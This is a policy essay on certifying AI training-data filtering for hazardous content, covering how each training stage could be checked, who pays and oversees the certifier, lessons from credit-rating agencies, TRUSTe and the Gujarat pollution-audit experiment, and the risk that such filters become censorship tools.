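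Fine-tuning would be the easiest training stage to add to the check. Its datasets are small enough for experts to read a good share of them, and hardware attestation has already worked on fairly large models at this stage.

For private data such as emails, the steward could send its filter to the company's servers and take away only the error rates and a hash of the data. This would avoid creating another large collection of people's emails. The steward would still need a signed training record to know that the company had trained on the same messages that it had run through the filter.

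Synthetic data could undermine a certificate without breaking any of its terms. A developer could train one model on unfiltered text, have it write millions of documents, and train the certified model on those. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model without a dangerous capability can't pass it on through its output, so the main risk comes from models outside the rules. It would be sensible to require that any model used to generate training data have its own certificate. The steward should also test the generated text, because no filter is perfect.

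Much of the training data in reinforcement learning doesn't exist until training begins, because the model produces it by attempting tasks and then learns from its scores. Choi and colleagues say their procedure can't handle this, because the developer can't fix the order of data it doesn't yet have. A steward could inspect the tasks and the scoring method beforehand and read a sample of the attempts later. It should pay particular attention to tasks where the model can search the web, since the model might read pages that the steward removed.

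Documents retrieved during use never enter the model's weights, but a filtered model can still use hazardous text it is given. A steward could certify a company's internal library, but not the live web. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest checking retrieved material for harmful content when the model receives it, which is a job for whoever runs the model.

To cover a finished product, a steward would have to link the certificates for each stage. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe how signed records could do this. The fine-tuning record would include the hash of the pretrained model, the compression record would include the hash of the fine-tuned model, and the last hash would identify the model that customers use. If a record were missing, customers could see that a stage had gone unchecked.

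Checks on training data cover an open-weight model only until the developer releases the weights. Anyone can then fine-tune the model on any data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that about $80 of computing was enough to undo the effects of the filtering.

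## Who pays the steward and who oversees it

Signed training records, replayed training runs and inspections all require a developer to open its systems to outsiders. Unless a law requires this access, a developer will agree to it only if it expects to gain more than it loses, and it will prefer a steward that causes little trouble.

### What a developer gains and risks

The simplest benefit to a developer is sharing the cost of virologists, labelled documents and test training runs with competitors. A certificate could also serve as evidence in court that the developer took reasonable care. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, proposed making certification by an approved private body a defence against some injury claims. A hospital choosing between two similar models might also prefer the certified one.

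Copyright is probably the biggest risk. A steward's records would show where the text came from, and a court could order the steward to hand them over even if its contract promised secrecy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies hide pretraining details partly because of copyright and partly because of competition. A developer with an unusually good data source won't want outsiders to learn about it. xAI objects to California's disclosure law for the same reason.

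Checking a corpus by reading a sample of 30,000 documents would take 20 full-time experts about three weeks, and a corpus that fails has to go through the process again.

The developer pays for a careful filter, but much of the benefit goes to the public. Chan and colleagues call safety a public good for this reason, and expect companies to leave others to pay for the data that makes models safer. A voluntary steward would have the same funding problem.

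The steward's bargaining power depends on how much a developer would lose without it. In a hypothetical example, building its own web corpus would cost a developer $10 million, while using the steward's would cost $7 million in fees, delay and legal risk, so the developer signs up. If synthetic text and private user data later replace half of the web text it needs, building its own corpus might cost only $5 million. Using the steward's would still cost about $7 million, so the developer would leave. Legal protection wouldn't lose its value in the same way, so a steward may do better to offer that instead of data.

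### When the certified company pays

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, have the longest record of the conflict a steward would face. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies whose bonds it graded, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

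A fifth of a category is a modest bias, but the agencies later had much more money at stake. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest agencies doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex financial products. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In its final conclusions on the crash, the commission wrote that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. Developers who read only a steward's certificate could make the same mistake.

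Some evidence favors issuer pay. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* reports that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, possibly because issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. A developer might likewise show more of its corpus to a steward it pays.

Having someone else pay the steward may only change the direction of its bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated a company higher when an important client stood to profit from its success, and lower when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company had sophisticated investors. A steward that depended on publishers' money might similarly find safety reasons for removing news articles.

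A certifier with low standards can also attract the wrong customers. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against SiteAdvisor, an automated service that looked for spam, spyware and scams. A seal is useful evidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. Edelman's counts show the opposite:

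- trustworthy sites with a seal: 874 ÷ 516,183 ≈ 0.17%
- untrustworthy sites with a seal: 50 ÷ 13,198 ≈ 0.38%

Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so having the seal was weak evidence that a site was less trustworthy.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for some practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed. In response to the findings, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. But the FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe, which had been charging sites up to $7,999 a year, paid $200,000 to settle, or less than $200 per skipped check.

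TRUSTe seems to have started well. In January 1998, none of its 28 certified sites was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, which used the sites' later behaviour. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites were. The same could happen to a steward if careful developers signed up first and gave its certificate a good reputation, and less careful developers then paid for certification to benefit from that reputation.

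BBBOnLine, a competitor with stricter checks, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the study were untrustworthy, although that is too few to establish a statistically significant difference from ordinary sites. Applicants faced a backlog, and the programme issued only 631 certificates before closing to new applicants. A strict steward could have very few customers unless a law or a large buyer requires its certificate.

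### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that better incentives can fix a flawed audit system comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, plants there that could cause serious pollution had to choose and pay a private firm to audit them each year. The rules already looked strict, since no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

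Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system was largely corrupt anyway. Auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

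The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
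4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The changes cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The old audits were especially inaccurate for particulates, a form of air pollution. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, but auditors reported only 7% as doing so. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

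In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since higher pay alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and rechecks alone would be weak if auditors still won business by being lenient.

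Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and that plants pay a fixed fee.

### What carries over to a corpus

Rechecking should work even better for a corpus than for a factory, because a second auditor can use a hash to confirm that it is testing the same files, while a factory's pollution varies from day to day. Flat fees would also carry over to corpus audits, as would the warning sign from Gujarat, an audit priced below the cost of the work. By that test, Fairly Trained's fees are far too low to cover a search for virus protocols.

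The numbers are less favourable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of plants. Few organisations could test a corpus for hazardous virology, and only a small number of developers train the largest models. If two stewards were qualified, a developer could cultivate both, and random assignment would achieve little. Occasional rechecks would be weak as well. A steward that issued five false certificates a year, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, would escape all rechecks with probability

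0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A regulator with so few certificates to oversee should simply recheck every one.

The Gujarat plants also had to meet a legal limit, and a regulator could order their electricity cut off. No comparable law sets a maximum number of virus protocols per million documents, so an honest report about a bad corpus might have no consequences. A developer can move a training run to another country much more easily than a textile company can move a dye works.

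A steward's mistakes would also be harder to learn from than a rating agency's. Regulators can compare ratings with which bonds later default, so a Senate panel could suggest that the US financial regulator rank rating agencies by accuracy (Insurance Journal, 2011). If someone misused a model's knowledge of virology, investigators might never trace that knowledge to a document that a steward had missed. A regulator could therefore rank stewards only on artificial tests, such as the share of planted documents they found.

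### Ways to correct the bias

Most of the possible remedies need someone other than the steward to act.

| Remedy | Who would have to act | Nearest example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment of auditors | A regulator with a list of approved auditors | Weak: companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose their own certifier |
| Central fee pool | A legislature, or an industry body that every large developer joins | Weak: Fairly Trained charges its applicants directly |
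| Repeat checks | A regulator, or the steward by contract with a second auditor | Amazon's follow-up audit, which covered management and not a corpus |
| Liability for false certificates | Courts, legislatures and consumer-protection agencies | General laws against deceptive claims, which also cover AI certificates |
| Public funding | Governments | Britain's AI Security Institute, which has helped test filters but doesn't certify corpora |
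| Procurement rules | Government departments and large companies | A July 2025 US order on political neutrality in the language models that agencies buy |
| Insurance | Insurers, and customers who demand cover | Policies that firms such as Armilla and AIUC began offering in 2025 for losses caused by AI products |

The Gujarat package is the most convincing because it has been tested. To apply it to corpora, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer above a certain size, choose the auditor, and pay a second team to repeat the tests. Bonuses for accuracy would need careful design, because rewarding only the number of hazardous documents found would lead auditors to flag ordinary virology as well.

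Industries tend to resist such changes. When Congress reformed company audits in 2002, three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Insurance Journal reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crash, did little to change who pays for credit ratings.

Liability could work without assigning auditors. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable if they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its seals, and a law could make such disclaimers ineffective. The steward's liability should depend on what it certified. One missed virus protocol wouldn't make a certificate of 95% recall false if the steward had tested properly, but a certificate for a test it never ran would be false even if nobody came to harm. Unlimited liability for any harm would probably leave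 no one willing to be a steward.

Procurement is probably the quickest route, since a health ministry could require a certificate in its next contract. The 2025 American order shows that a government can influence models through its purchasing, though that order concerned political bias. Purchasing rules don't affect models the government doesn't buy, including open-weight models from abroad.

Insurers have an incentive to check a steward's certificates because they lose money if they rely on a bad one. This could work well for leaks of personal data, which are fairly common and have costs an insurer can estimate. But an epidemic caused with a model's help would be too rare to price from past claims and too expensive for any insurer to cover.

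Public money would free the steward from its customers but make it dependent on politicians. Chan and colleagues prefer to fund the steward with part of the revenue from licensing the trust's data. A share fixed by law wouldn't depend on the outcome of any one review, though the steward would still earn more when developers sold more.

### Blame for mistakes

A steward will probably be blamed more for removing too little than for removing too much. If a filter misses a virus protocol and someone misuses it with a model's help, reporters will ask who approved the corpus. If the filter removes thousands of useful papers, a model may be slightly worse at helping vaccine researchers, but no one will notice. A steward that fears blame will therefore tend to remove too much, although fees from developers who want as much data as possible push it the other way.

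The invented thresholds for a corpus of 500 million documents show how much this could matter. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one removed about 60 harmless documents for each extra hazardous one, and moving from medium to low removed about 1,000. Suppose the public would accept losing up to 100 harmless documents to remove one hazardous document.

| How many harmless documents the steward will give up for one hazardous document | Threshold it chooses | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed |
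| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, because it depends on developers' fees | High | 100,000 | 0.5 million |
| 100, as the public would want | Medium | 25,000 | 5 million |
| 2,000, because it fears a scandal | Low | 5,000 | 25 million |

The two pressures are likely to affect different documents, so they may not cancel out. Developers will push to keep chemistry papers and computer code, which improve their products, but few will push to keep a small online forum about sexual health or pages in a language with few paying customers. A steward under both pressures could be too lenient with the first group and too strict with the second.

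Publishing both recall and the false-positive rate would show whether the steward removes too much. A regulator could also judge the steward on both, using planted harmless and hazardous documents. Authors and researchers need a way to contest removals, with deadlines and an independent appeal, much like the process proposed for the Pathogen Data Board. Most authors will never learn that a filter removed their page, so an official advocate for excluded material could bring cases on their behalf.

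### Censorship and capture

A filter that finds virus protocols can also find political dissent if someone changes the word list and the labelled examples. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this argument in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, which covers both filtering and later methods such as training a model to refuse. They consider filtering the most expensive of these methods to misuse, because it requires retraining a model, but also the deepest. A model can't supply information that was missing from its training unless someone adds it later.

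Their main example is China, where a 2023 regulation requires generated content to reflect "socialist core values". They cite press reports that Chinese companies have removed "problematic" material from training data and compiled lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has been building a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text, which makes the newspaper a kind of data steward.

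Censorship in one country can affect models built in others. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state controls had already filtered the available text in that language. If a steward's corpus became the standard source for many developers, political removals from it could affect their models in the same way.

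A steward in a democracy could come under similar pressure. Chan and colleagues imagine a government that wants a model for its intelligence services and pushes the trust to release data despite the privacy risks, or one that makes the trust remove embarrassing facts. Companies could lobby the government, corrupt board members or buy off people who hold data. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting company influence by disclosing the sources of the board's funding, setting strict conflict-of-interest rules and having civil-society groups conduct regular reviews.

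Developers already decide what to filter, and nobody outside reviews their decisions. A company could remove criticism of its owner from a corpus today without its users finding out. Ball and Hackemann describe developers' power as "extraordinary, and often unchecked", and they want companies to release their data and methods at least to independent auditors. A steward that audited developers' filters would do part of what they ask.

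This is a good argument for outside review, but a weaker one for giving a single body control over what gets removed. Private filters at least differ, so a fact missing from one company's model may survive in another's. Ball and Hackemann want to preserve this variety through competition between models. They also acknowledge the view that a government can censor without any of these tools by banning a foreign model. But people usually know when a model is banned, whereas a missing document is hard to notice.

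Secrecy makes the danger worse. A steward has a good reason to hide its list of virology terms, and the same secrecy could hide a few political names on that list. Several safeguards would help:

- **A closed list of targets.** The law that creates the steward could name the categories it may remove, such as practical methods for spreading dangerous pathogens. Adding a category would take a public vote in the legislature.
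- **Published reasons.** The steward could explain each category and threshold, and report how many documents it removed from each language and subject, without identifying the hazardous pages.
- **Tests for political removal.** Outside groups could plant accounts of protests, corruption cases and disputed history in the raw corpus, then report how many the filter removed. A good virology filter should remove almost none.
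- **Reviewers whom the government didn't choose.** Opposition parties, universities and foreign partners could each nominate people to inspect the secret list.

None of these measures would restrain a government that controls the legislature, the courts and the reviewers. Ball and Hackemann therefore also want tests of finished models that work without the developer's cooperation. Researchers abroad could use such tests to look for history missing from a model, though they couldn't tell from a poor answer whether a filter, later training or a hidden instruction caused it.

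Several competing stewards would make political control harder, but competition can also lower standards. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. If developers could choose among stewards, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient.

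The solution may be to have several stewards but not let developers choose which one tests for the most hazardous material. A regulator could set one minimum test for that material and assign a steward to carry it out. For everything else, such as violent stories or old medical advice, stewards could publish different corpora and developers could choose freely among them.
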